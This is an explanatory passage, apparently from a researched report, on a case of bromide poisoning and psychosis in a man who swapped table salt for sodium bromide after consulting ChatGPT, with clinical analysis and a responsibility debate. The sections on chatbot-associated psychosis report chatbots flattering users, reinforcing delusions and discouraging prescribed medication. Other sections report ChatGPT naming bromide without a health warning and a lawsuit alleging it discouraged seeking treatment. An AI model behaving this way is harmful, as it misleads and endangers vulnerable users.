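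Nobody seems to have run a trial of antipsychotics for bromism, which is now so rare that a trial would be hard to organise. Doctors therefore have to reason from other kinds of secondary psychosis. *Clinical Management of Synthetic-Cannabinoid-Induced Psychosis* reviews treatment for psychosis caused by laboratory-made cannabis-like drugs. It includes a 23-year-old man with delusions of persecution who recovered after receiving intravenous saline, two antipsychotics, a mood stabiliser and a sedative. A 29-year-old man with visual hallucinations also recovered, and the only drug listed for him is lorazepam, a sedative. Single cases cannot show how much the antipsychotics helped, and bromide stays in the body far longer than most recreational drugs.

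### Transfer and discharge

Once fluids and electrolytes had made the man medically stable, he moved to the inpatient psychiatry unit. Doctors had first kept him in hospital to monitor and replenish his electrolytes, but by the time he moved, he still needed to be there mainly because of psychosis. Live Science, in its 2026 retelling, gave only the electrolytes as the reason for his three weeks in a hospital bed.

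As his symptoms eased, his doctors tapered the risperidone and stopped it before he left the hospital. After a first episode of schizophrenia, doctors usually continue an antipsychotic for at least a year because relapse is common. Stopping so soon makes sense only if his doctors expected the cause to be gone or nearly gone.

### How much bromide was left

Eichenberger and colleagues report no second bromide level. They say only that the man's chloride reading and anion gap returned to normal. A simple formula gives the possibilities, if his level was 1,700 mg/L when he arrived:

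level = 1,700 × (½)^(days ÷ half-life)

After 21 days, about 500 mg/L of bromide would remain if the half-life were 12 days (1.75 half-lives), and about 13 mg/L if it were three days (seven half-lives). The last column below assumes that the half-life was 12 days once he was home and that he took no more bromide.

| Half-life in hospital | Level after 21 days | Level two weeks after discharge |
|---|---|---|
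| 12 days throughout | 505 mg/L | 225 mg/L |
| 6 days throughout | 150 mg/L | 67 mg/L |
| 3 days for the first 5 days, then 12 | 212 mg/L | 95 mg/L |
| 3 days throughout | 13 mg/L | 6 mg/L |

Three weeks of continuous saline diuresis is unlikely, particularly on a psychiatric ward, so the bottom row is probably too optimistic. The top row is probably too pessimistic, given the change in his anion gap. If his gap would have been 6 without bromide, the bromide had lowered it by 27, to −21. For the gap to rise to 3, the bottom of the normal range, that effect had to shrink to 3, a ninth of its original size.

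If the error in the chloride reading was proportional to the bromide, his bromide also fell to a ninth, or about 190 mg/L. A fall that large takes just over three half-lives, so his average half-life in hospital was at most about 6.6 days. Assuming a natural gap of 9 instead leaves about 340 mg/L and gives a half-life of up to nine days. Both estimates suggest that he cleared bromide faster than an untreated person would, but they are rough because the doctors did not publish the final gap or their laboratory's normal range for it.

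Intravenous fluids do not always clear bromide much faster. The 12-year-old girl treated by Chegondi and Totapally received them after her doctors stopped her potassium bromide, and her anion gap rose only from −52 to −41 in three days. That change suggests her bromide had fallen by about a fifth, hardly more than it would have without treatment. She still improved, but she was also recovering from influenza.

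Patients often feel better long before the bromide is gone. *Bromism from Daily Over Intake of Bromide Salt* describes a woman whose symptoms improved within eight days of stopping the drug, though her bromide level took nearly two months to fall. The bromide's half-life was about 10 days, so more than half of it would still have been in her blood on the eighth day. Skyscape's chapter therefore gives the goal of treatment as the end of symptoms, not a particular bromide level.

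The outlook for bromide poisoning is generally good. *Intoxications related to bromide use* (Lelievre and Deguigne, 2025) reviewed eight cases that a French poison centre recorded between 2000 and 2022. The patients' bromide levels on admission ranged from 90 to more than 2,120 mg/L, so at least one was higher than the Seattle man's. All eight recovered without lasting harm after they stopped taking bromide and received saline.

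The Seattle man was still stable without medication when his doctors checked on him two weeks after discharge. They do not say whether he had gone back to table salt. If he had returned to a diet low in chloride, his kidneys would have removed the remaining bromide more slowly.

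## Whether bromide caused the psychosis

The man recovered while his body was clearing bromide, but he was also taking an antipsychotic and probably eating better than he had for months. His recovery alone therefore doesn't show what made him psychotic. Eichenberger and colleagues diagnosed bromism from his blood results and history. They don't give a formal psychiatric diagnosis and say little about other possible causes of the psychosis.

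### Secondary psychosis, primary psychosis and delirium

ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, lists secondary psychoses separately from schizophrenia and other "primary" psychotic disorders, according to *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11*. A psychosis caused by bromide would be secondary, whether the patient took the bromide as a medicine or in place of salt.

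Delirium is a disturbance of attention and awareness that usually develops over hours or days and comes and goes. The patient may not know where he is or be able to follow a conversation. Delirious people often also have hallucinations and delusions, and poisons are a common cause of delirium, so doctors have to check for it before they diagnose a psychotic disorder.

*Clinical Approaches to Late-Onset Psychosis* lists features that should make doctors look for a secondary cause, including an unusually late first episode, no personal or family history of psychiatric illness, visual hallucinations, confusion and other medical symptoms. The man was 60 and had no psychiatric history, and he had visual hallucinations and several physical complaints. His family history has not been published. Schizophrenia usually starts in early adulthood, and people who have it hear voices more often than they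 see things. The man's age, history and symptoms made a physical cause likely, but they would fit many causes besides bromide.

### The formal criteria

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has a category for psychosis caused by drugs, medicines or toxins. PsychDB's *Substance/Medication-Induced Psychotic Disorder* lists five criteria for it. Empendium's *Key elements of the DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for common psychotic disorders* gives the same core requirements for the current edition, DSM-5-TR.

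| Criterion | Evidence in the man's case | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Delusions, hallucinations or both | He believed his neighbour was poisoning him, and he heard and saw things that were not there | Yes |
| B. Symptoms began during or soon after exposure, and the substance can cause them | He hallucinated after three months of bromide, a known cause of psychosis | Yes for the hallucinations, probably for the paranoia |
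| C. An independent psychotic disorder does not explain the symptoms better | He had no psychiatric history and was well without medication five weeks after admission | Probably |
| D. The symptoms did not occur only during delirium | His neurological examination was normal on arrival, but his doctors describe no test of attention or orientation | Uncertain |
| E. Significant distress or impairment | He tried to escape, and his doctors detained him | Yes |

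Under criterion C, symptoms that last about a month after severe intoxication ends suggest an independent disorder. The man was well five weeks after he entered hospital. Bromide leaves the body slowly, so his severe intoxication may not have ended until a week or more into his stay, which would put his recovery within about a month of its end.

Keshavan adds in *Substance- or Medication-Induced Psychotic Disorder* that the delusions and hallucinations should go beyond what usually accompanies simple intoxication. The man heard voices and thought his neighbour was poisoning him, which goes well beyond the dullness and sleepiness of ordinary bromide intoxication.

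Delirium is harder to exclude. On admission he was alert enough to describe his diet and his home distilling, which suggests a clear mind. But within a day he began seeing things and became more paranoid, and both his very low phosphate and his high carbon dioxide can cause delirium. Because delirium fluctuates, a normal examination on arrival doesn't rule it out the following night. *Substance Use Disorders and the Psychosis Spectrum* advises doctors to distinguish psychotic symptoms in a clear-headed patient from those of intoxication, withdrawal or delirium. Published answers to questions about the date and place would have helped in assessing whether he was delirious.

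If he was delirious the whole time, he would not meet criterion D, and the formal diagnosis would be delirium caused by a substance. This would mainly change the name of his illness, not its cause. In the 1940s, Max Levin listed delirium as one of the four kinds of bromide psychosis.

### The argument for bromide

The case that bromide made him psychotic rests on six claims:

1. He began eating bromide before he became psychotic.
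2. The level in his blood was very high.
3. His symptoms match earlier descriptions of bromism.
4. He had no psychiatric history.
5. His psychosis eased as his chloride reading and anion gap returned to normal.
6. He stayed well after he stopped taking risperidone.

Nobody has published the date his paranoia began. One criterion in MSD Manuals' *substance related psychiatric disorders* is that symptoms appear within a month of intoxication or withdrawal, and not before the person used the substance. His hallucinations probably meet this criterion, since staff first learned of them in hospital. But he already suspected his neighbour when he arrived, and that suspicion could have begun before he started taking sodium bromide. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) refers to "progressive paranoia preceding hospitalization", but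 the case report it cites describes his paranoia growing only after admission.

This gap matters most because if he had held the same fixed belief for a year, a primary psychotic disorder would become a serious rival explanation. Bromide could still have made it worse. A relative or friend might have known when he changed, but Eichenberger and colleagues mention no account from one.

He also got worse in hospital, after he had presumably stopped eating bromide, but bromide leaves the body slowly. With a half-life of 12 days, his level would have fallen by less than 6 per cent in the first day, and even with a half-life of three days, by only about a fifth. He was still heavily poisoned, and strangers kept offering him water he did not trust.

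Alcohol or sedative withdrawal is another common reason patients start hallucinating soon after admission. His normal blood alcohol does not rule it out, because withdrawal begins as alcohol leaves the body. But withdrawal usually raises the pulse and blood pressure, and he was already paranoid when he arrived with normal vital signs. His doctors do not report how much he normally drank.

Blood bromide levels predict symptoms poorly. Chegondi and Totapally use a treatment range of 200 to 1,000 mg/L for children with epilepsy, and the top of that range is more than half the man's level. They write that their 12-year-old patient had no neuropsychiatric symptoms or skin lesions at 691 mg/L, after two years on potassium bromide. This seems to conflict with the altered consciousness she arrived with, but her influenza, a temperature of nearly 41 °C and a blood pressure of 65/39 could easily explain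 that. They also call the link between level and symptoms uncertain.

Dogs tolerate even higher levels. Bennekou and colleagues report that vets who treat epileptic dogs with bromide alone aim for 2,000 to 3,000 mg/L. In one experiment on six beagles, two became unsteady and weak in the hind legs at about 4,000 mg/L, and the others showed few or no neurological signs. Dogs can't report paranoid thoughts, so these figures are a better guide to bromide's effects on coordination than to psychosis.

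Published thresholds can also be misleading. Rayamajhi and colleagues cite 1,000 micrograms per 100 ml, which is only 10 mg/L, as a threshold for severe toxicity. Sangster's volunteers had far higher levels without becoming seriously ill, so the figure must be wrong, possibly because of a unit error.

The man's bromide level of 1,700 mg/L proves heavy exposure, but it does not by itself prove that bromide caused his psychosis, because some people would probably not have become psychotic at that level. This weakens one argument for bromide as the cause but gives no reason to suspect another cause.

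Paranoia and hearing voices occur in every kind of psychosis, so they are weak evidence of bromide poisoning. His new acne is better evidence, because acne seldom starts at 60. But his doctors don't mention slurred speech, which bromism often causes, and he complained of insomnia, whereas many patients with bromism are drowsy. He described his physical symptoms after his doctors had begun to suspect bromism, so their questions may have prompted him to mention them.

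The man had no psychiatric history, and a first psychosis at 60 was unlikely to begin by coincidence during the three months he took bromide. As a rough calculation, suppose 30 people in 100,000 develop a first psychotic illness each year, which is close to the usual estimates. The chance in any three months is then about 1 in 13,000. If even 1 per cent of people with a bromide level like his became psychotic from it, bromide would be about 130 times as likely an explanation as coincidence.

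People who replace their table salt with an industrial chemical may be more prone to psychosis than most. Even if the man's risk was 20 times the ordinary one, bromide would still be almost seven times as likely to be the explanation. The 1 per cent figure is a cautious guess, given how often doctors saw mental illness in patients with bromism.

During the same hospital stay, the man's doctors gave him fluids, minerals and risperidone, and he was also eating hospital food. Any of these could have helped him recover. Eichenberger and colleagues published no daily record of his symptoms or bromide level, so readers can't check whether his symptoms eased as the level fell.

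Older cases show how patients fared before antipsychotics existed. Seguin's manic patient went home well thirteen days after the asylum stopped his bromide, some 75 years before the first antipsychotic drug. Keshavan also writes that when a substance does not act through dopamine, observation may be enough, sometimes with a drug for anxiety. Bromide is thought to work mainly through chloride channels, so the man might have recovered without risperidone, though perhaps more slowly and with more danger to himself.

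The timing offers some further support. His anion gap suggests that his bromide had fallen to about 190 to 340 mg/L by the time he went home, and Sangster's volunteers had similar levels for weeks without becoming psychotic.

He was off medication when his doctors checked on him two weeks after discharge, but that was too early to rule out schizophrenia. People who stop an antipsychotic after a first episode often stay well for months before relapsing. *Medical evaluation of first presentation of psychotic symptoms in children and adolescents* reviewed patients' records for up to 12 months to see whether the first diagnosis held.

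Longer follow-up would not exclude every primary disorder either. In acute and transient psychotic disorder, as ICD-11 defines it, a person becomes psychotic suddenly and recovers within three months, often completely. A patient with that illness could have had the same three-week hospital stay and been just as well at the check-up. The bromide, the acne and the blood results make it a poorer explanation here than bromide poisoning.

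PsychDB lists several predictors of later schizophrenia in people with substance-induced psychosis, including male sex, a young age at first diagnosis and long hospital stays. Family history is the most important. The man's age suggests a lower risk, but nobody can estimate it properly without his family history.

### Contributing causes

The missing date of onset and the short follow-up could in principle overturn the diagnosis. His vitamin deficiencies, low phosphate and possible earlier traits are weaker objections, because each could have made him more vulnerable while bromide remained the main cause.

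Vitamin B12 deserves the most attention because a serious deficiency damages nerves and can cause paranoia and hallucinations, sometimes before the patient becomes anaemic. It can also cause fatigue and unsteadiness (ataxia), both of which the man had along with his psychosis. His doctors do not say that they gave him B12, but they very probably did once they found the deficiency, and psychiatric symptoms can improve within weeks of treatment.

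B12 deficiency fits the rest of the case poorly. The liver stores enough B12 to last for years, so his deficiency had probably been developing since long before he bought sodium bromide, and it would be a coincidence if it caused psychosis during the three months he was taking it. A lack of B12 also does not explain his acne. Most importantly, blaming B12 alone means assuming that 1,700 mg/L of bromide had no serious effect on his mind. The deficiency may well have made him more vulnerable to bromide, but the published account does not give the B12 level needed to judge how much.

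His other deficiencies are less likely to have contributed to his psychosis. A lack of folate can contribute to depression and slow thinking, and a lack of vitamin C to tiredness and low mood, but neither is a well-known cause of hallucinations.

Very low phosphate and high carbon dioxide could both have impaired his thinking on the first day, but they do not easily explain the weeks that followed. By the time he moved to the psychiatry unit, his doctors considered him medically stable after fluids and electrolytes, yet he still needed psychiatric care. Bromide would have been leaving his body throughout those weeks.

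Packer suggests in Psychiatric Times that the man may have had undiagnosed paranoid tendencies before his psychosis, or at least orthorexia, an unhealthy preoccupation with eating only pure or healthy food. She argues that any psychiatrist would ask about these in a man who distils his own water for fear of contamination. His doctors don't mention such a fear, and people also distil water because of its taste, the state of their pipes or something they have read.

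Orthorexia is still plausible. He had restricted his diet until he was short of three vitamins, and he then removed chloride from it as an experiment. But orthorexia would better explain why he ate the sodium bromide than why he heard voices. A suspicious temperament could have shaped his delusion, so that when bromide disturbed his mind, he suspected his neighbor of poisoning him. He may also have begun distilling water during the three months he took bromide, in which case the distilling may have been an early symptom. Packer herself points out that people can develop bromism without any earlier psychiatric condition.

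### Chatbot-associated psychosis

Because ChatGPT played a part in his choice of salt, some writers have grouped the man with people who became deluded while talking to chatbots. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) notes that chatbot-associated psychosis is not a recognised diagnosis. Most reported patients started with everyday questions and gradually developed unusual beliefs as the chatbot agreed with them. Their delusions typically involve a spiritual awakening, a conscious or godlike AI, or a chatbot that loves the user back, and hallucinations are rare.

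Au Yeung and colleagues think the main mechanism is sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. They trace it partly to training in which people rate a model's answers and prefer those that match their own beliefs. The user's ideas influence the chatbot's replies, which strengthen those ideas in turn.

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old medical professional, Ms A, whose brother had died three years earlier. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using ChatGPT and tried to find out whether he had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT wrote that it could not replace him, but also that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with him. She recovered on medication and relapsed three months later, again after losing sleep.

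Even in Ms A's case, it is uncertain how much ChatGPT contributed. She took a prescription stimulant and described herself as prone to magical thinking, and her second set of delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement. Pierre and colleagues still concluded from her chat logs that ChatGPT helped to form her first set.

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a patient whose illness has fewer competing explanations. He was a student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness, no drug use and no sign of physical disease. Over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, he became manic. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market, which would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. Seven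 months after discharge, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

In both of these cases, the patient's delusions developed from the conversation. The man with bromism got an idea from ChatGPT, but the harm came from the salt he then ate. The bromide would have affected his brain in the same way if he had found the idea in an old chemistry book. His reported delusion was about his neighbour and had nothing to do with AI.

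A chemical and a chatbot conversation can also both contribute to a psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. ChatGPT supported his belief in a spiritual awakening and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. Shah and Morrin, who had a transcript to examine, consider the drugs the more likely cause. The Seattle doctors had no transcript, so nobody can rule out that their patient also discussed his neighbour with ChatGPT, but nothing in the published account suggests he did.

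Reviewers have not always distinguished the two kinds of case. Pierre and colleagues mention the bromide case as the only earlier report they knew of in the psychiatric literature, but attribute the man's psychosis to sodium bromide. Shah and Morrin also cite it, and explain that their own patient's case differed because the chatbot engaged with that patient's psychotic experiences at length.

Abesadze and colleagues list him as case 4 in a table of 35. They correctly describe his illness as bromide poisoning that followed misinformation from a chatbot, but in their abstract they present all 35 as cases in which psychotic symptoms began or worsened in connection with generative AI. Only five entries concern a single identifiable patient. Others are opinion articles, reviews and studies of therapy apps, and one is an experiment from 2005. The paper proposes a "delusional feedback loop", in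 which a chatbot repeatedly validates a distorted belief, but this does not match what is known of the Seattle man's illness.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found 28 whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis (*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, 2026). In 18 of them the chatbot amplified existing symptoms, and in six it became the object of the delusion. Only three were previously healthy people in whom it acted as a "catalyst" by triggering new symptoms.

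The categories concern the effect of chatbot use on psychosis, although the last definition, read literally, could include the man with bromism, who might never have eaten sodium bromide without ChatGPT. Treatment depends on whether chatbot use or bromide caused the psychosis. Shah and Morrin's patient had a care plan that restricted his access to ChatGPT. That restriction would not have helped the man with bromism if he had kept eating sodium bromide.

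## What ChatGPT contributed

News stories about the man often run together four claims about ChatGPT:

1. It named bromide as a replacement for chloride.
2. It recommended bromide as something to eat.
3. Its answer led him to buy sodium bromide and eat it.
4. He would not have done so without ChatGPT.

ChatGPT very likely mentioned bromide, and its answer probably influenced the man. There is almost no direct evidence that it recommended eating bromide, and nobody can test what he would have done without ChatGPT's answer.

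### The missing conversation

Everything known about the conversation comes from what the man told his doctors at least three months later, as he recovered. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises what he read in one sentence and does not quote him. He had just been psychotic, so he may have misremembered details. But he does not seem to have been looking for an excuse, since the doctors describe replacing salt with bromide as his own experiment and do not suggest that he blamed ChatGPT.

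The doctors had no access to the conversation log. They do not say whether they asked the man to open it, although ChatGPT normally keeps conversations in a user's account until the user deletes them. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, use the case to argue that harm from chatbots is largely hidden from doctors, regulators and researchers. They write that only the company operating a chatbot can see an exchange, but they overlook the user's saved copy. They are still right that the harm is largely hidden, because nobody else can examine the conversation unless the user or the company shares it.

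Asking ChatGPT the same question again can show what kind of answer it tends to give, but it cannot recover the missing answer that the man read. A chatbot picks each word partly at random from the likely next words, so the same question can produce different replies. The doctors point out that earlier messages in a conversation also affect later answers.

The version he used is also uncertain. The doctors inferred from the timeline that it was "ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0". A forum post, *ChatGPT Caused Psychosis via Poisoning*, points out that OpenAI never officially used the name "ChatGPT 4.0", which could mean GPT-4 or the later GPT-4o. The post suggests it could have been GPT-4o because free users had access to that model but not to GPT-4. Its author finds this possibility worrying because GPT-4o is the model most often linked to chatbot-associated psychosis.

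The man's answer probably did not come from GPT-4o. After he told his doctors about his experiment, they ran their own test with ChatGPT 3.5, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in July 2024. If they used the ordinary ChatGPT website, he must have asked his question by about April 2024, a month before GPT-4o came out. If he used the free version then, his answer came from GPT-3.5. The date is not certain, because software developers could still use GPT-3.5 after July.

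### Whether ChatGPT recommended bromide as food

According to the case report, the man had read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". It is unclear whether the quoted remark came from ChatGPT or the doctors. Live Science treated it in 2025 as the doctors' comment. *The Guardian*, in a story reproduced by the AI Incident Database, presented it as part of what the man had read and wrote that he took sodium bromide despite it.

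If *The Guardian* is right, the man ignored a hint that the swap was not meant for food. But the remark may be the doctors' own guess about an answer they never saw. The word "likely" fits a guess better, and the forum poster also took it as speculation. The guess is sensible, since people use sodium bromide instead of chlorine products to disinfect hot tubs, but we can learn little from it about what ChatGPT actually said.

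Many retellings are more definite than the case report. Gizmodo wrote that ChatGPT had apparently told the man he could "safely" make the swap. Al-Sibai wrote in the Futurism article *Man Follows ChatGPT’s Advice and Poisons Himself* that he had asked for a good alternative to sodium chloride and that ChatGPT had advised sodium bromide. Packer also wrote in Psychiatric Times that AI recommended it. None of them cites the conversation itself, so they add no evidence.

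The AI Incident Database's headline is more cautiously worded, with a "reportedly", but its summary says ChatGPT allegedly suggested bromide "without safety warnings". The doctors reported a missing health warning only in the answer ChatGPT gave when they tested it themselves. They do not say whether the man saw a warning.

ChatGPT's contribution depends as much on what the man asked as on what it answered. His doctors write that he consulted ChatGPT while considering how to remove chloride from his diet, but they do not say whether he told it this. If he did, an answer that suggested bromide was in effect dangerous dietary advice. If he asked only what can replace chloride, bromide was an ordinary and correct chemistry answer, and the idea of eating it may have been his.

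### Repeating the question

Eichenberger and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. They presume a medical professional would have asked. They do not report the date of the test, the full reply, or how many times they tried.

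When the doctors asked ChatGPT their own question, its answer included bromide, which supports the man's claim that ChatGPT named it. The answer is much weaker evidence that ChatGPT would have suggested bromide to someone planning a meal. The question, as the doctors report it, did not mention food, and chemists replace chloride with bromide in many reactions.

Live Science's August 2026 retelling omits this distinction. Live Science reported that the doctors asked how to remove chloride from the diet and that ChatGPT "once again" suggested a bromide salt, which would have been a far more damaging result. The case report describes no such question, and Live Science's own 2025 article described the test correctly.

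The news site 404 Media got a similar answer from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, two days after the case report appeared. Its article, *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*, led to several others. Al-Sibai quotes one of the site's questions as "what can chloride be replaced with?" ChatGPT suggested "other halide ions", meaning ions of elements chemically similar to chlorine, and gave sodium bromide as an example, which also reads like a chemistry answer.

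ChatGPT then asked for more context, which it had not done in the doctors' test. Al-Sibai reports that it still never warned against sodium bromide and seemed to overlook that people mainly use sodium chloride as table salt. VICE also reports that ChatGPT gave no warning about toxicity and kept treating the sodium salts as interchangeable after asking for context.

ChatGPT's answer to 404 Media would be the best available evidence that it could recommend eating bromide, if 404 Media had already told it that the salt was for food. Neither retelling quotes the follow-up questions, so it is unclear whether 404 Media had. The retellings also do not name the model. OpenAI released GPT-5 on the same day, but VICE thought an earlier version was probably responsible.

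According to the forum post, the model's training text almost certainly covered the dangers of bromide, because Wikipedia's page on bromism lists psychosis as a symptom. That is probably true, but an answer can still mention bromide without mentioning the danger. A chatbot tends to match the style of the question, and chemistry texts about swapping one ion for another seldom discuss what happens to someone who eats the product.

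Current chatbots seem to do better. In October 2026, Illingworth asked four chatbots the man's question and five common health questions. None repeated the mistake, and he concluded that the problem now is what the answers leave out.

The test was small. If he asked each chatbot once, chatbots that failed 53 per cent of the time would still give four good answers in a row about one time in 20. The wording of the question also matters, and nobody knows exactly what the patient asked. A chatbot is much more likely to identify the danger if the question mentions salt or diet than if it mentions only chloride.

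No published study seems to have repeated the question on current models. The closest study is a broader audit in *BMJ Open*, which epocrates' *Confident answers, shaky facts* (2026) summarises for doctors. Researchers evaluated 250 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok and found that the chatbots often gave misleading or incomplete health information. The summary lists nutrition among the high-risk areas. The audit appeared in April 2026 and must have tested older models than those available in October, so it does not contradict Illingworth's result. But it suggests that a good answer about bromide is a poor guide to answers about other diets.

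### Whether the answer changed what he did

According to his doctors' account, the man's own reading led him to want to avoid chloride before he knew what to replace it with. Nothing in the account suggests that ChatGPT gave him that goal, but it seems to have named a substitute.

He then found a seller, ordered sodium bromide and ate it for three months. A search for its name would probably have turned up its dangers and its history as a sedative. The published account omits whether he searched, what product he bought and what warnings were on the label.

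The claim that ChatGPT influenced him therefore rests on his word and on the order of events. This is reasonable evidence, because he had no obvious reason to invent the consultation and ChatGPT readily gave the answer he described when tested. The doctors word their claims cautiously, using "influenced by" in their title and writing that the case highlights how AI "can potentially contribute" to preventable harm. An automatic classification in the AI Incident Database goes further, listing AI as the main cause and filing the case under false or misleading information.

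His own reading had apparently not led him to bromide, which is the best reason to think he would not have eaten it without ChatGPT. Modern health advice does not include using sodium bromide as a seasoning. The usual salt substitute, potassium chloride, would not have suited him because he was avoiding chloride.

But he was determined, he had studied nutrition, and there are few simple salts to choose from. Anyone looking for a salt like sodium chloride without the chloride might try replacing the chlorine with one of its neighbours in the periodic table, and bromine is one of the closest.

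He could even have found the idea in old medical writing. *Bromide of Sodium*, an 1871 medical note, reports that Dr Meredith Clymer of New York thought sodium bromide tasted very like common salt and could replace it in foods such as bread, butter or eggs. Clymer usually gave epilepsy patients 20 grains three times a day, or about 3.9 g a day in total, which is close to the top of the 2 to 4 g a day that the Seattle man probably ate.

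Clymer wanted his patients to have the drug's effects, not a healthier salt. Still, his advice shows that a person could arrive at the same swap without a chatbot. ChatGPT probably made the swap more likely and certainly could have made it quicker, but the evidence cannot establish that ChatGPT was necessary.

### The debate over responsibility

Eichenberger and colleagues object mainly to information given without context. They think it "highly unlikely" that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to a patient who wanted a substitute for table salt. Clymer doesn't really contradict this, because he was treating epilepsy more than a century before regulators removed bromide from American medicines.

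This argument holds even if everything in ChatGPT's answer was true. The doctors' more general warning about "scientific inaccuracies" fits the case less well, because bromide can replace chloride in chemistry. They also set a high standard by comparing ChatGPT with an expert. The man could have used a textbook or a search engine instead, and he wouldn't have had to explain why he wanted to know. But a chatbot can ask for a reason, as ChatGPT did in 404 Media's test, so it is fair to expect more of it than of a textbook.

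FOX 10 Phoenix's *ChatGPT dietary advice sends man to hospital with dangerous chemical poisoning*, a story from Fox News, includes similar explanations from two outside commentators of how such an answer could arise. Jacob Glanville, who runs a biotechnology company, suggested that ChatGPT had taken a common replacement in chemical reactions and offered it as a salt alternative. He had not seen the conversation either, so this is a plausible reconstruction. He also placed some of the responsibility on users, who he said have to apply their own common sense.

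Harvey Castro, an emergency doctor, placed more of the responsibility on developers and regulators. He pointed out that the US ban on bromide in medicines does not cover chatbot recommendations, and called for chatbots to check health answers against medical databases and flag risks automatically. Such a flag could have helped the Seattle man whatever his exact question was, because the name of a poisonous salt could trigger it even if nobody had mentioned food.

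Packer thinks the coverage made too much of AI. She argues that ordinary human acts, even innocent ones, can do as much harm but attract fewer clicks. Her own patient poisoned himself with Bromo-Seltzer long before chatbots existed. She is right that people can get bromism without a chatbot, and that the illness is no worse when a chatbot was involved. But ChatGPT may still have played a part in the Seattle case, and chatbots may make such accidents more common.

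Packer also notes that regulation once made bromism rare. Limits on selling sodium bromide to the public could likewise protect people, no matter where they got the idea of eating it.

OpenAI's published replies did not discuss the man's conversation. In August 2025 a spokesperson referred Live Science to the company's terms, which exclude using its services to diagnose or treat any health condition and tell users not to rely on the output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. The company told Fox News that its safety teams were working to reduce risks and that it had trained its systems to encourage people to seek professional guidance.

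Neither part of that reply fully fits the case. The man had no diagnosed illness and was not trying to treat one, although the broader warning against relying on ChatGPT alone does apply to him. Training a chatbot to send people to a doctor helps only when a question looks medical, and "What can chloride be replaced with?" does not. This may be why the doctors got no specific health warning.

Live Science asked OpenAI again in 2026 but had received no reply by the time the article appeared. The site instead quoted OpenAI's instruction that users verify information and exercise independent judgement "in decision-making about a patient". In OpenAI's *Service Terms*, that clause applies to ChatGPT for Healthcare, a separate product, and not to a member of the public asking ChatGPT about his own food.

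OpenAI's current consumer terms, the *Terms of Use* (2026), place most of the risk on users. Users must check that an answer is accurate and suitable before using it, and they rely on it at their "sole risk". As far as the law allows, the terms cap OpenAI's total liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. These terms took effect in January 2026, so the man accepted an earlier version.

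In October 2025 OpenAI had also reworded its usage policies to bar tailored medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". It told CTV News that this was not a new change to its terms. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, one critic, Leong, saw an open attempt to shift responsibility to users, while OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, defended ChatGPT as a great resource for understanding health information.

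OpenAI has since introduced ChatGPT Health, which it says is designed for "health and wellness". The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that the terms for this product, too, exclude diagnosis and treatment and leave users to evaluate the answers. A company that invites questions about health can't easily rely on people knowing when not to trust the answers. The Seattle man had studied nutrition and still thought he was improving his diet.

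DeVerna and colleagues want the law to hold the companies more responsible. They would extend doctors' malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance and remove any protection for harmful AI-generated health content under Section 230, a US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Whether that law covers a chatbot's answers is unsettled.

A German case points the same way. According to DeVerna and colleagues, Munich's Regional Court told Google in May 2026 that its AI-written search summaries must no longer repeat false claims about publishers. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and held that a disclaimer telling users to verify them did not remove Google's responsibility. The ruling is preliminary and concerns damage to reputation, so it is only weak evidence of how a court might treat medical harm.

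An American lawsuit may test the question more directly. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026, according to a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. He alleges that ChatGPT advised him about his own symptoms and discouraged him from seeking treatment before a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him. He argues that it was practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor". If the Seattle man brought a similar claim, he would first have to show what he asked and what ChatGPT answered.
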